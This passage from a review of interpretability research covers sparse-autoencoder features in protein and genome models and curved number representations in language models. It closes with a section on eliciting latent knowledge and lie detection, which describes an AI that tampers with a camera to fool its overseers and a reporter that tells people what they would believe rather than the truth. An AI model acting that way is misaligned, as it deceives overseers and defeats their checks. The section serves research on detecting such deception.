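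The two accounts differ most clearly in what they predict for the middle of a region. If a feature is a mixture of landmarks, tokens can lie anywhere between the landmarks, but if it is a loop, as in InceptionV1's curve block, the middle should be mostly empty whenever the feature is strongly present. Fel and colleagues call their support for the landmark account preliminary and present the account as a working hypothesis.

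## Biology: features in protein and DNA models without an annotation

A researcher can check whether a neuron in an image network responds to curves by looking at the pictures that activate it. Features in a biological model are harder to check because even specialists can't tell what most stretches of a protein or genome do just by reading them.

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often several hundred long, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. There are 20 standard amino acids, so biologists write a protein as a string of letters. Protein language models usually learn to predict hidden letters from the rest of the string. DNA has four bases, also written as letters, and genome language models often learn to predict the next base in a sequence. Neither task requires any information about what a sequence does.

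Researchers interpret features by comparing them with databases of biologists' annotations, such as "this stretch binds zinc". These databases have many gaps. A feature that matches no annotation may be noise, may mark something known that nobody has recorded for that protein, or may correspond to a category that biologists have not described. The gaps also distort the scores for how well features match annotations, because a feature that correctly marks an unrecorded site counts as a false positive.

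### Matching features to a protein database

In *InterPLM*, Simon and Zou (2024) trained SAEs on a small version of ESM-2, a widely used family of protein language models. Each of this model's six layers outputs 320 numbers per amino acid, and each SAE had 10,240 features. Simon and Zou compared the features with 433 kinds of annotation from Swiss-Prot, a database that human experts review.

Features were often much more specific than annotations. One fired on just two positions in a type of domain (a section of a protein that folds as a unit) that is hundreds of amino acids long. It never fired anywhere else, so its precision was 1, but it covered only 1.1% of the annotated amino acids. The usual F1 score would be

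2 × 1 × 0.011 ÷ (1 + 0.011) ≈ 0.02,

although the feature finds every such domain in the test data. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature fired anywhere inside it, which raises the score to 1.

With this measure, Simon and Zou counted a feature as a match if its F1 score was above 0.5 on two separate sets of proteins. In the best layer, 2,548 features matched an annotation, compared with at most 46 of the 320 original entries, which they call neurons. They consider this strong evidence of superposition. The raw counts exaggerate the difference because the SAE has 32 times as many entries; 25% of features matched, compared with at most 14% of neurons. The variety of matches is more informative, since the features covered 143 kinds of annotation and the neurons only 15. But these "neurons" are entries of the residual stream, so the result does not settle the debate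 about neurons in the narrower sense.

A control experiment showed that the matches depend on what ESM-2 learned. When Simon and Zou shuffled the model's weights and trained new SAEs, hundreds of features still responded to particular amino acids, but none matched the Swiss-Prot annotations.

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) studied a larger ESM-2 model and found that its features often divide proteins differently than textbooks do. Biologists use one word, "helix", for a common spiral shape. The SAE had several narrower features, such as one for the beginning of a helix and one for helices buried inside the protein, but no general helix feature. Many other features were specific to a protein family. One fired strongly on the central helix of beta-lactamases, enzymes that break down penicillin, and only weakly on similar helices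 in other proteins.

As with the curve detectors, some of these boundaries come from the SAE. Adams and colleagues found more family-specific features when they made the dictionary larger or allowed fewer active entries. In *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, Hou, Liu and Shen (2025) added a training term that encourages features to activate coherently along the sequence, and their SAE identified known motifs (short recurring patterns) much better than a standard SAE. The number of matches therefore depends on the SAE as well as the protein model.

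Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *ProtSAE*, used annotations to guide the training itself. This made the features easier to interpret, but because the labels shaped the features, a match between them is weaker evidence that the protein model divides proteins that way. The annotations also cannot guide training towards categories they don't include.

### Features that match no annotation

Swiss-Prot annotations labelled fewer than 20% of the features in InterPLM across all layers. To study features beyond these matches, Simon and Zou asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to describe each feature from examples of proteins that activated it to different degrees. Claude then used the description to predict the feature's highest activation on other proteins. Across 1,200 features, the median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72, and it hardly depended on how well a feature matched Swiss-Prot.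 One described feature responds to a "hexapeptide beta helix", a known structure that Swiss-Prot does not annotate.

This suggests that many of the unmatched features are not noise. But Claude also saw the database's information about each new protein, so it could often have relied on the protein's name or family. The method works best for features that correspond to something already recorded and is least suited to confirming an unknown category.

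Some apparent errors turned out to be missing annotations. One feature fires on a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a motif found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot. In the unlabelled protein, the sequence around the active position closely resembled the labelled motifs, and another database, InterPro, lists a Nudix motif for that protein. Another feature revealed missing labels for a domain called peptidase S1. Both cases were gaps in one database rather than new biology. A third feature suggests where some bacterial enzymes bind a sugar compound and magnesium, but Simon and Zou say this still needs validation.

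Interventions can at least show that the protein model uses a feature. Collagen, the main protein in tendons, has the amino acid glycine at every third position, and three features in ESM-2 follow this pattern. When Simon and Zou strengthened these features at one glycine, the model also gave glycine a higher probability at a hidden position three places later. Features that respond to glycine in general affected predictions only at the position where they were strengthened.

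An unlabelled feature may reflect biology, but it may also reflect a quirk in the training data, such as the overrepresentation of well-studied protein families. To test whether it reflects biology, researchers could mutate the amino acids it marks and measure whether the protein still works. They should compare the results with those of mutations at unmarked positions that have changed equally little during evolution, because mutations at such positions tend to do damage whether or not the feature marks them.

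There are many candidate features. Adams and colleagues used linear probes on SAE features to predict properties such as how well a protein withstands heat. Some of the most useful features matched known causes. Others had no known function, and the researchers treat those as hypotheses. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), the activations of 16,384 features from a newer model, ESMC, are now public for 6.8 billion proteins.

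### Predicting contacts without physics

A feature can also match biology well without representing the process a biologist has in mind. ESM-2's activations can be used to predict contacts, which are pairs of amino acids that end up close together when the protein folds. Evolution offers a simpler way to predict contacts than learning the physics of folding. If one amino acid in a contact mutates, a matching change in the other often preserves the fit, so the two tend to vary together across related proteins.

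Zhang, Wayment-Steele and colleagues (2024), in *Protein language models learn evolutionary statistics of interacting sequence motifs*, tested whether ESM-2 relies on physics, on a stored pattern for each protein family, or on stored pairs of short motifs that tend to touch. They first examined 18 shortened versions of proteins, each missing part of a folded domain. One version of myoglobin, which stores oxygen in muscle, lacks two helices that normally cover a water-repelling surface. Without them, the rest of the protein would probably not keep its shape. But ESMFold, a structure predictor built on ESM-2, predicted that the rest would keep almost exactly the shape it has in the complete protein. AlphaFold2, which compares related sequences directly, made the same prediction. Nobody had measured the shapes of the shortened proteins, so the case against these predictions rests on physical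 reasoning.

Zhang and colleagues then hid a whole protein except for two touching segments of 11 amino acids each, and gradually revealed more of it. Revealing the amino acids next to the segments restored the predicted contact about 2.5 to 3 times as effectively as revealing random ones. The predicted contact often appeared suddenly. In a protein called SusD, the model predicted no contact between two helices with 13 extra amino acids revealed beside each one, but predicted it fully with 14. This sudden change looks more like recognising a stored motif than calculating forces.

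In *Mechanistic evidence that motif-gated domain recognition drives contact prediction*, Nainani, Reimer and colleagues traced two of these sudden changes through the model. They ran it on two almost identical inputs, one from just before the contact appeared and one from just after, and swapped SAE activations between the runs. Keeping about 0.02% of the activations from the second run preserved 70% of the contact signal. Features in an early layer detected short patterns, such as an isoleucine two positions further along, and influenced later features that recognised whole domains. The model may therefore use protein families as well as pairs of motifs, a possibility that Zhang and colleagues had not excluded.

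The study also shows that a close match between a feature and a label can be misleading. In one layer, features labelled with domains the protein lacked contributed about four times as much to the prediction as features labelled with its own domain. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. Alternatively, the labels may be too narrow, since the researchers based them on the 20 proteins that activated each feature most strongly. A feature may represent something that several families share, even if one family dominates its top examples.

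### A virus feature in Evo 2

Evo 2 is a genome language model trained to predict the next base in DNA sequences, using 9.3 trillion bases from all domains of life. In *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues trained an SAE on one of Evo 2's layers and searched for features that were more active in stretches of DNA with a particular annotation.

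The model had features for many known parts of genomes. In humans and many other organisms, the coding parts of a gene (exons) alternate with stretches that the cell cuts out (introns). Separate features responded to coding regions, to introns, and to the first and last bases of an exon. The features also picked out exons and introns in the genome of the woolly mammoth, which was not in the training data. This shows that they work beyond the human genome, but it is not a very demanding test, because the mammoth is a mammal and a close relative of living elephants.

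Another feature responds to prophages, which are viral genomes inserted into bacterial DNA. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of DNA, many taken from viruses, that bacteria store between repeated sequences and use to recognise the same invaders later. The feature still fired when Brixi and colleagues scrambled the spacers, so they concluded that Evo 2 associates spacers with viruses instead of having memorised viral sequences.

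The scrambled spacers no longer contained viral DNA, so in these cases the feature must have been responding to the surroundings, such as the repeats. It may represent something like "viral DNA, or a place where viral DNA usually appears". Biologists would not normally group these, but grouping them could help predict the next base if both kinds of region have similar sequences.

*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested the feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. In some genomes it fired cleanly on the prophages, but in others it was noisy or fired mostly elsewhere. Its smoothed and filtered activity scored 0.636 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A classifier trained on Evo 2's activations scored 0.680, and the best conventional tool about 0.79. The feature therefore carries information about prophages, but "prophage" describes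 it only approximately.

Lindsey and colleagues also examined what lies behind apparent false alarms. They took 305 regions that at least two genome models had flagged as viral but that had no annotation in the reference data, and reviewed each by hand:

| Verdict | Regions |
|---|---|
| Likely virus | 22 |
| Possible virus | 92 |
| Weak signs of a virus | 113 |
| Other mobile or inserted DNA | 47 |
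| Unlikely to be a virus | 31 |

Only 7% of the candidate regions were likely to be missing annotations. Lindsey and colleagues think most of the rest are mobile elements, stretches of DNA that can move between genomes and resemble viruses. Their verdicts clearly support this for only 47 regions, and the largest group remains ambiguous. The candidates came from several models rather than from the SAE feature, but they show that treating every unmatched activation as a discovery would be risky.

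Laboratory experiments could settle some of these cases. Certain chemicals cause working prophages to leave the bacterial genome and produce virus particles. If an unannotated region did this, the models would have detected a real virus. A negative result would be weaker evidence, since many prophages have lost the genes they need to produce particles.

### A map of species

Evo 2 also seems to place related species near each other. The interpretability company Goodfire ran DNA from more than 2,400 species of bacteria through the model and averaged each species' activations into one point. They linked each point to its 27 nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two species as the shortest path through these links. This distance had a correlation of 0.78 with evolutionary distance, which biologists estimate from the accumulated differences between species. Goodfire then trained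 a linear map to a smaller space to make the angles between species match evolutionary distance. The correlation in this space was 0.98, even for branches of the evolutionary tree left out of training.

*(Re)Finding A Phylogenetic Manifold In Evo2* (2026) tried to reproduce this work and found much weaker correlations of 0.38 and 0.50 for 2,458 species. The 0.50 was measured on the same species used to fit the map, which should have raised it. The project took less than a week, and the species came from only three parts of the dataset, so they may have covered the evolutionary tree unevenly. The results support the claim that the activations reflect evolutionary relationships, but not that they do so almost perfectly.

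Evo 2's distances might correlate with evolutionary distance simply because related bacteria tend to have similar proportions of the four bases and similar short sequences, which averaging over a genome preserves. To test this, researchers could calculate distances directly from these counts, without a neural network. If Evo 2's distances predicted evolutionary distance much better than this baseline on unfamiliar branches, the model would have to represent more than these statistics. Researchers could also build a tree from the activations and check whether it branches in the right places, since two sets of distances can be correlated even if many branches are wrong.

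Human classification may also have influenced Evo 2's map, because part of the model's training data contained tags naming the biological groups a species belongs to. The reproduction left these tags out of its inputs, but the model had already learned from them. Training a model without the tags would show how much of the geometry comes from the DNA sequences.

### Fragment length and Alzheimer's disease

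In medicine, a model may rely on a familiar quantity that researchers did not expect to matter. Dying cells release fragments of DNA into the blood. The company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion weights, on human DNA that included such fragments. The training data also recorded methylation, small chemical marks on DNA that help control which genes are active. Prima Mente then used the model's activations to train a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

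Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* examines what this classifier relied on. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, so the researchers expected the classifier to rely mostly on methylation. Linear probes could read both methylation and fragment length from its activations. The result for length means little on its own, because a fragment's length is just the number of bases in the input. But by a gradient-based estimate, nine SAE features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine were strongly correlated with fragment length.

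The activations for different lengths of DNA formed a U-shaped curve. Goodfire reports that the curvature is unusual near 147 and 167 bases, although the article describes the curvature at 167 as a minimum in one place and a peak in another. About 147 bases of DNA wrap around one of the cell's protein spools, and the adjoining linker brings the total to about 167. The unusual curvature suggests that Pleiades represents biologically meaningful lengths, but not that those lengths differ in people with Alzheimer's.

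To test that, the researchers built a much simpler classifier. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate variables, and kept the 11 that were most consistently useful in the original group. They then tested the classifier on 25 people from a separate study, alongside classifiers built from other kinds of data. The scores below are the probability that a random patient ranks above a random person without the disease, so 0.5 is chance:

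| Data used | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

Fragment length did better than chance in the new group, which is the best evidence for the result. The evidence that it works better than methylation is much weaker, because the intervals overlap widely.

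The researchers also tried the final classifier on people with Parkinson's disease, where it scored 0.51. Goodfire sees this as a sign that the signal may be specific to Alzheimer's. However, a classifier that failed on new samples would give the same result. A better test would include patients with each disease in one study, with all samples processed the same way.

The way a laboratory handles blood can affect the length of the DNA fragments. The simple classifier compares regions only within the same person, so an effect that lengthened all fragments equally would mostly cancel out. But white blood cells that broke open while a sample was waiting, for example, could affect some regions more than others. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect such confounders instead of the disease.

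No independent group appears to have confirmed the finding, and Goodfire says validation in larger groups is under way. GEN, a biotechnology news outlet, reported that Pleiades detected early Alzheimer's and Parkinson's with an 89% success rate, rising to 97% when combined with protein markers. Those figures are for the full model and two diseases, so they do not show that the signal comes from fragment length.

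To test how much the classifier depends on fragment length, researchers could select fragments so that patients and controls had the same distribution of lengths in every region, then run the original classifier again. If it still worked, it would depend on length less than the SAE suggests. To find out whether the lengths reflect the disease, they could follow healthy people over several years, process all the blood identically, and check whether the pattern appears before symptoms do. They would also need to trace the unusual fragments to the cells that released them, since even a reliable marker could come from a consequence of the illness, such as medication, rather than from the disease itself.

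## Language: weekdays, months and position in a line

In Pleiades, the activations for DNA fragments of different lengths lay along a curve. Language models also represent some ordered quantities as curves. Researchers have closely studied the curves for weekdays, months and the position of a word in a line of text.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in order around a circle, and the months in the same way. An analyst might have expected a separate on-off feature for each weekday, or a single direction running from Monday to Sunday.

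A linear probe suits this arrangement poorly, as it does the angles in the modular addition networks. If the days lay on a perfect circle, the probe would explain only 66% of the variance in the day's number (1 for Monday, 7 for Sunday).

### When two dimensions make one feature

A point on a circle has two coordinates, so one could try to describe the circle as two one-dimensional features. Engels and colleagues call a feature irreducible if no such split works, however one rotates or shifts the axes. A split works if the coordinates are statistically independent, as the latitude and longitude of places might be, or if the data is a mixture in which some of the points lie along a single line, as when two features never occur together.

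The two coordinates of a point on a unit circle depend on each other. If the first is 1, the second must be 0, and if the first is 0, the second must be 1 or −1. A circle is also not a mixture, because a line crosses it at most twice. But a line can pass through any two of seven separate points, so a strict test would reject the weekdays. The researchers therefore use two graded scores. The first is the least information that either coordinate gives about the other, across all choices of axes. The second is the largest share of points that fit into a narrow band around a line, which is 2/7 for seven points evenly spaced around a circle.

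To find such features, the researchers relied on the fact that SAEs tend to cover a curved feature with many similar directions. They grouped the directions in an SAE's dictionary by similarity, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and scored the results. Among 1,000 groups from GPT-2, the group for weekdays ranked 9th, the one for years of the twentieth century ranked 15th, and the one for months ranked 28th. The researchers could not interpret most of the other high-scoring groups, and they do not know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

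### Moving a day around the circle

Engels and colleagues then tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". The models' correct answers were:

| Model | Weekdays | Months |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 of 49 | 143 of 144 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 of 49 | 125 of 144 |
| GPT-2 | 8 of 49 | 10 of 144 |

Guessing would give about 7 and 12, so GPT-2 has the circles but can't do the task.

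For the other two models, the researchers trained a pair of linear probes to read the cosine and sine of the day's angle. They moved the activations to another day's place on the circle and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so that only the circle could indicate which day the prompt had named. They repeated this for every prompt with each of the other days or months, for a total of 294 weekday trials and 1,584 month trials. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole layer's activations.

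The researchers measured the effect as the model's score for the original answer minus its score for the new one, so a negative number means the new answer scored higher. In layer 8 of Mistral, the average was −2.58 with a plane fitted to these prompts and −2.01 with the plane the SAE found. With the same two planes in layer 6, the fitted one failed (0.03), but the SAE's still worked (−2.32). The SAE's plane was therefore less specific to one layer, and the SAE found it without using any labels for the days.

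### Counting characters in a line

The second case is from *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, such as old emails and source code. The model has to work out how many characters the current line already contains, how wide the lines are and how long the next word is, but its input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) that does not include their lengths. In the main example, lines can be 50 characters wide, the current line has 42, and the next word is "aluminum". With a space before it and a full stop after it, the word takes up 10 characters, but only 8 are left, so the model predicts a line break.

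A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 explained 98.5% of the variance in the character count, although the average activations for each count from 1 to 150 formed a twisting curve rather than a straight number line. Six dimensions contained 95% of the variance between these averages. Removing those dimensions mainly harmed predictions where a line break came next, and replacing the activations for 42 characters with the average for another count changed whether the model predicted a break.

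### Rotating one curve against another

The token for each line break carries the width of the line it ended, on a similar curve. An attention head can compare this width with the current count by applying a linear transformation to each and taking the dot product. In a simplified version, suppose that the model stores a count i at an angle of 2i degrees on a circle, and a width k at 2k degrees. The dot product is then the cosine of 2(k − i) degrees, which is highest when the line is already full. If the head first rotates the count by 16 degrees, the dot product becomes

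cos(2(k − i − 8)°),

which is highest when eight characters are left, whatever the width of the line.

This would not work on a number line, because the dot product would be i × k. A line with 42 of its 50 characters filled would give 2,100, while one with 20 of its 120 filled would give 2,400, even though the first has 8 characters left and the second has 100.

Gurnee and colleagues found attention heads that rotate the real curve in this way, so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. One head can't distinguish every number of characters left. In the simplified version, a head whose response peaks at 8 characters left responds equally at 5 and 11, and one of Haiku's heads gives similar outputs for 5 and 17. But other heads in the same layer use different offsets, and the sum of the heads' outputs has a distinct position for each number of characters left. These positions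 lie on another curve, mostly in two dimensions.

Late in the network, the model represents the number of characters left in the line and the length of the next word along nearly perpendicular directions, so a single weighted sum can determine whether the word fits. On real text, such a sum ranked a position before a line break above a position without one 91% of the time. Some errors arise because the model cannot always predict the next word.

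Several attention heads in the first two layers produce the count. Each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break, at about four characters per token, and corrects it for unusually long or short tokens. The researchers noticed that some of these heads also attend to "@@", which marks positions in records of changes to code. When they inserted "@@" into the aluminium example, this disrupted the heads' attention and the prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tested had only a moderate effect. They found this unusual error by using their account of the mechanism, which is good evidence for that account.

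### Why a curve separates nearby counts

A curve also helps the model tell neighbouring counts apart. To represent 150 counts on a straight line, the model would need either very large activations for the highest counts or very small gaps between neighbours. Large activations don't help much, because transformers repeatedly rescale their activations to a standard size. On a curve, every count can have a vector of about the same length.

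Bending the curve through more dimensions widens the gaps further. Take points on a circle, (cos θ, sin θ), and add a second circle that goes round five times as fast:

(cos θ, sin θ, cos 5θ, sin 5θ) ÷ √2.

Every vector still has length 1, but neighbouring points are now about 3.6 times as far apart. However, some distant points become similar. The dot product is about −0.10 for points 36° apart but rises to 0.65 for points 72° apart. Gurnee and colleagues call this pattern ringing and found it in Haiku's character counts.

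### One curve or ten features

Before finding the curve, the researchers tried probes and interventions without SAE-like features. They made little progress because they probed for quantities that the model did not represent cleanly, such as a combination of the current position and the line width. They also had not expected to find the line width only on the line-break tokens.

They then trained a model similar to an SAE, with 10 million features, and found ten that respond to the character count. For example, one is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widen as the count increases. Two features are active for most counts, and their relative strengths give a position between them, so ten features can approximate the curve for all 150 counts.

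The features and the curves describe the same variable. The features were easier to discover, but describing the computation with them requires listing many interactions between features for the count, the width and the characters left. With the curves, one rotation replaces most of that list. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra effort of using features a "complexity tax". Their larger and smaller dictionaries divided the count into similar ranges, unlike the SAEs that cut circles into ever finer slices, although some features did split further by line width.

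The result may not extend to every ordered quantity. In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar tested bracket depth, indentation, table position and the size of numbers in three open models. They found clean curves when a model could work out the quantity from individual tokens, and more complicated or incoherent representations when it had to combine information from different places. Haiku's character count is an exception, because it forms a clean curve even though the model has to add up the lengths of many tokens.

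### Where the shapes come from

The statistics of text may explain why models represent calendar terms in circles. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) shows that how often the names of two months appear near each other depends mostly on the interval between the months. It also proves that word embeddings trained on text with this pattern arrange the months in a circle.

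The four seasons give a smaller example. Suppose we score how much more often than chance two seasons appear together, and each season scores 3 with itself, 1 with its neighbours and 0 with the opposite season:

| | Winter | Spring | Summer | Autumn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Spring | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Summer | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Autumn | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |

Word embeddings keep the strongest patterns in such a table, called its top eigenvectors. The strongest has the same value for every season, so it does not distinguish them. The next two, which are equally strong, contrast winter with summer, (1, 0, −1, 0), and spring with autumn, (0, 1, 0, −1). Using these two as coordinates puts winter at (1, 0), spring at (0, 1), summer at (−1, 0) and autumn at (0, −1), in order around a circle. With twelve months, the strongest patterns that vary are a cosine and a sine that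 repeat once a year, and weaker waves that repeat more often add ripples.

The months still formed a circle when Karkada and colleagues removed every co-occurrence of two months from the statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" also depend on the season, and they were enough to put the months in order. The proofs cover only word embeddings, but the predicted shapes closely matched those in the activations of large language models.

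Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) explain why compression favours such arrangements in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*. They trained a small network to compress and rebuild lists of the words in passages from Wikipedia, and it placed the months in a circle. Overlap between features was useful here, rather than noise as in the standard account of superposition, because "December" and "Christmas" often occur together and each helped the network rebuild the other. In a test with twelve artificial features, the circle appeared only when the network had fewer than six dimensions. With nearly twelve dimensions, the network gave each feature its own direction.

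*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument to other symmetries. It proves that, under these symmetries, the embeddings consist of entries from irreducible representations, the same matrices that appeared in the card-shuffling networks. The paper uses this result to explain why language models place celestial objects on a sphere.

Another explanation, from Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025) in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, is that bending a curve into more dimensions lets later layers calculate more functions with a weighted sum. For example, if a model stores only a number z between 0 and 1, no weighted sum can peak in the middle of that range, but if it also stores z², the weighted sum z − z² peaks at ½.

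The two explanations are compatible but have different implications for interpretability. Word embeddings contain the circle even though they do no calendar arithmetic, so finding the circle in a language model is not evidence that the model calculates with it. Word co-occurrence is a less likely explanation for the line-breaking curve, because the character count is not a word in the text and the model has to compute it.

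### Does the model calculate with the circle?

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) argue that the shape of the representation matters for behaviour. When they moved Llama 3.1 8B's activations from one weekday to another along the fitted curve, the most likely answer passed through the days in between. When they moved the activations in a straight line, the answer jumped between non-adjacent days. Moving along the curve also kept the outputs closer to the model's normal ones, with a deviation of 0.34 for weekdays and 0.36 for months, compared with 0.93 and 1.09 along the straight line.

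But Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that the same model adds months as ordinary numbers, not by moving around the calendar circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 into February. The sum appears at layer 18, but the researchers could not reliably find a circle for the answer until layers 22 to 25.

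They confirmed this by transferring activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems. The model then output numbers such as 14 and never a month. It also distinguished 9 from 21, although both correspond to September. In more than 60% of cases, the output was either the expected sum or exactly 100 more. A group of 28 neurons in layer 18 does most of the adding for months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. Removing them reduced accuracy on plain addition from 95% to 24%.

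These neurons use circles that repeat every 2, 5 or 10 numbers, like those in earlier work on addition, rather than every 7 or 12. The researchers had to enlarge these circles to ten times their natural size to steer the answers with them. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* acknowledges that this leaves the account incomplete. The study also covers only one model and only questions that count forwards.

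This is consistent with the interventions of Engels and colleagues, who worked with other models. They changed which day or month the model read from the prompt, which would change the answer in the same way whether the model then rotated a circle or added 8 and 6. Their results show that the circle can supply the input to the calculation, but not that the calculation takes place on it.

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, question whether the weekday circle is continuous. Engels and colleagues had found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activations towards Sunday, and "very late" towards Tuesday, as if the circle also represented the time of day. Gupta and colleagues reproduced these shifts but found they were at most 6.3°, compared with 44° to 60° between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.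 Moving the activations halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted time for a train by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large change in a direction outside the circle changed the prediction by one to two hours.

For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations moved towards the centre of the circle, along the spoke for one of the two days, instead of around the edge, so the gaps between days do not represent uncertainty either. When the researchers steered around the circle from layer 2, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between. Wurgaft and colleagues, who intervened at layer 28 of 32, saw smooth changes. The researchers think this is because activations at that layer translate almost directly into output probabilities.

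On this evidence, the weekdays are seven separate states arranged in a circle. This is closer to the seven on-off features an analyst might have expected, except that neighbouring days have similar directions. The calendar may be an unusually favourable case for this view, since weekdays are discrete to begin with, and Gupta and colleagues leave continuous concepts such as colour to later work. This view fits the line-breaking curve less well, because neighbouring character counts are so close together that probes are typically off by about five characters, which leaves no obvious gaps between counts.

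## Truth and deception: reading what an overseer wants to know

A researcher studying how a language model represents weekdays can accept whichever description fits best, whether that is a circle or seven separate states. People who oversee a model have less freedom because they usually want to know one particular thing, such as whether the model believes what it has just written. If the model uses different variables from the ones in their question, they need a way to translate those variables into an answer.

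### Two reporters that agree in training

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the AI safety organisation Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes this problem using the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and looks for a plan whose predicted video people will like. Some plans would replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look fine. But an AI that predicts the video correctly must have taken the tampering into account.

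A person's picture of the situation has one variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" or "in the robber's bag". The AI may instead have a variable for every position in space that records what is there. In this simple case, we know how to translate the AI's variables into the person's by finding the position that contains the diamond and checking which of the person's values it falls under.

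One could train a "reporter", an extra part of the network that answers questions using the AI's internal computation. But people can provide training answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would fit those answers equally well. One, the direct translator, reads the AI's variables and reports where the diamond is. The other, the human simulator, works out what a person would conclude from the video. They disagree only when the video would fool people, which is when the overseer most needs the answer. If the training answers contain human mistakes, training favours the human simulator, because it reproduces them. *ARC's first technical report*, from the Alignment Research Center, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

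### Searching for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to train a probe for truth without human answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They turned each yes-or-no question into two texts, one answering "Yes" and one answering "No", and recorded the model's activations for both. They then subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not separate the two sets by their final word alone.

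If p₊ and p₋ are the probe's outputs for the two texts, between 0 and 1, training minimises the average of

(p₊ + p₋ − 1)² + min(p₊, p₋)².

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second prevents the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. Outputs of 0.9 and 0.1 give a loss of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, adjusted for bias towards one option, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Burns and colleagues also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. The accuracy of one model's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS remained at 82% to 84% on that model. CCS seemed to detect something other than the answer the model was about to give.

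However, nothing in the loss refers to truth. In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can achieve the lowest possible loss. For example, let h be 1 for questions with an even number of letters and 0 for the rest. A probe that outputs p₊ = h and p₋ = 1 − h has zero loss.

The proof does not show that training would find such a probe, so the researchers tested this on film reviews. When they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, CCS did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many probes identified the added word perfectly. In a more realistic test, they included in each prompt the opinion of Alice, described as an expert on film reviews. CCS then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. In another test,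 they described only Alice's general outlook, and almost half the probes still learned Alice's view on questions about companies.

A probe that detects the opinion of a character in the prompt is worryingly similar to ARC's human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect other methods based on logical consistency to have the same weakness. Most recent lie detectors use labelled data instead.

### Truth, association and negation

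Labels alone do not solve the problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, trained non-linear probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals and companies. The probes were right 81% to 83% of the time on scientific facts, which were not in the training data, but only 37% to 41% of the time on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Adding the original facts and negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy on the negated facts to between 53% and 60%.

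CCS did no better, with 50% to 57% accuracy on statements paired with their negations. In two of the three layers tested, the probes had mostly learned which statement contained the negation. Subtracting the averages should have prevented this, but it is fully effective only for linear probes, and the reported probes were non-linear.

Accuracy below 50% is informative, because it means that the probes had learned something that negation reverses. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggested that models may represent "close association", as between Beijing and China. For affirmative statements, a probe can learn either association or truth:

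| Statement | Closely associated | Negated | True |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | No | Yes |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | No |
| Paris is not in France | Yes | Yes | No |
| Paris is not in Japan | No | Yes | Yes |

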